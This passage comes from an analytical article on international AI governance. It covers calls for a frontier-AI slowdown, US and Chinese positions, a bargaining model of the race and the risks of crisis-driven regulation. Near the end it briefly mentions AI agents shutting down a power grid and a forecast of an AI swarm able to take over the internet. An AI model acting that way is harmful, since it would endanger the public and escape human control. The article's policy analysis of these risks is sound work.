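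Critics doubt his motives and his consistency. Karpf grants that the worry may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objects to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to stop pretending they needed permission, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A company can slow work on its own models without permission, but one that stops alone mostly just loses customers to competitors, which is why the July signatories wanted governments involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encourages others to do the same.

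### A leader that thinks it is winning

Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that would please only China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race. But on 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence, which acknowledges that its voluntary safeguards might one day become law. At the ceremony he said there would probably be no second place in superintelligence, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. If he believes that, he has little reason to share the lead with other countries.

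The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how such beliefs can prevent a bargain that would benefit both sides. Suppose leadership in AI is a prize worth 1, and an unrestrained race has a chance *r* of ending in a disaster that destroys it. A government that thinks it has a chance *w* of winning then expects *w* × (1 − *r*) from racing. If an agreement would cut the risk of disaster to 2%, it would leave 0.98 to divide.

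If both governments think the United States has a 90% chance of winning and China 10%, their expected winnings add up to 1 − *r* of the prize, where *r* is the risk of disaster. A deal can then satisfy both if they think *r* is above 2%, as long as the United States gets most of the prize. But if China puts its own chances at 30% and the United States still puts its own at 90%, the total rises to 1.2 × (1 − *r*), and no division can satisfy both unless they think *r* is above 18%.

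Both obstacles exist, although these numbers are invented. Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two, while the outside estimates cited earlier put the gap at nine months or less. He also dismisses the danger, telling an audience by telephone that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Racing looks better than any agreement if *r* is close to zero.

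The United States might be more willing to negotiate if its lead over China in AI shrank. It first agreed to cap long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based ones and the United States had 1,054. But if China caught up, neither country could pause for even a few months without falling behind, so an agreement would depend more heavily on inspections.

### What China has rejected

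China's government has rejected Amodei's version of a slowdown, though not necessarily every limit. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. A foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook.

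Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei argues that the restrictions preserve the lead that makes slowing down safe. Under that plan, China would have to accept limits while staying permanently behind. The ozone treaty offered China money and extra time, and an AI agreement would probably have to offer it something comparable, such as access to more chips, subject to inspection.

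Chinese officials have expressed fears about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security called in September for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, and Xi told Trump in November that AI must always remain under human control. Neither these statements nor the incident channel that China and the United States have agreed on commits China to slowing its developers.

### Waiting for a crisis

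If neither government will act now, a disaster might change their minds. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August.

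Those agreements were modest, and the arms race continued for decades. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a small crisis has little effect. A disaster large enough to persuade everyone might leave nobody able to respond. A crisis could also turn the two governments against each other. If AI agents shut down an American power grid, officials might suspect China before they suspected an accident.

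Rules made in a hurry can also be bad. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime, but did not define terrorism, and some governments used the order against their political opponents. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, and the US government later used it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. In 2014 an official privacy board reported finding no case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An emergency AI law could give similar powers to whoever was in office, and AI would make those powers easier to use.

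AI Frontiers concludes that mild limits now would spare governments much harsher ones later. The July signatories asked for even less. Mowshowitz defends their request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that people can support preparing to act without agreeing that it is time to act. Governments could train inspectors, negotiate thresholds and decide when emergency powers would expire before anyone had to slow down. But in a crisis, governments may ignore a prepared text or find that it deals with the wrong danger.

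Preparation would still save time that governments might not have. The Montreal Protocol took nine months to negotiate formally and more than fifteen further months to enter into force. If Amodei's forecast is correct, a swarm capable of taking over the internet would appear between March and September 2027.
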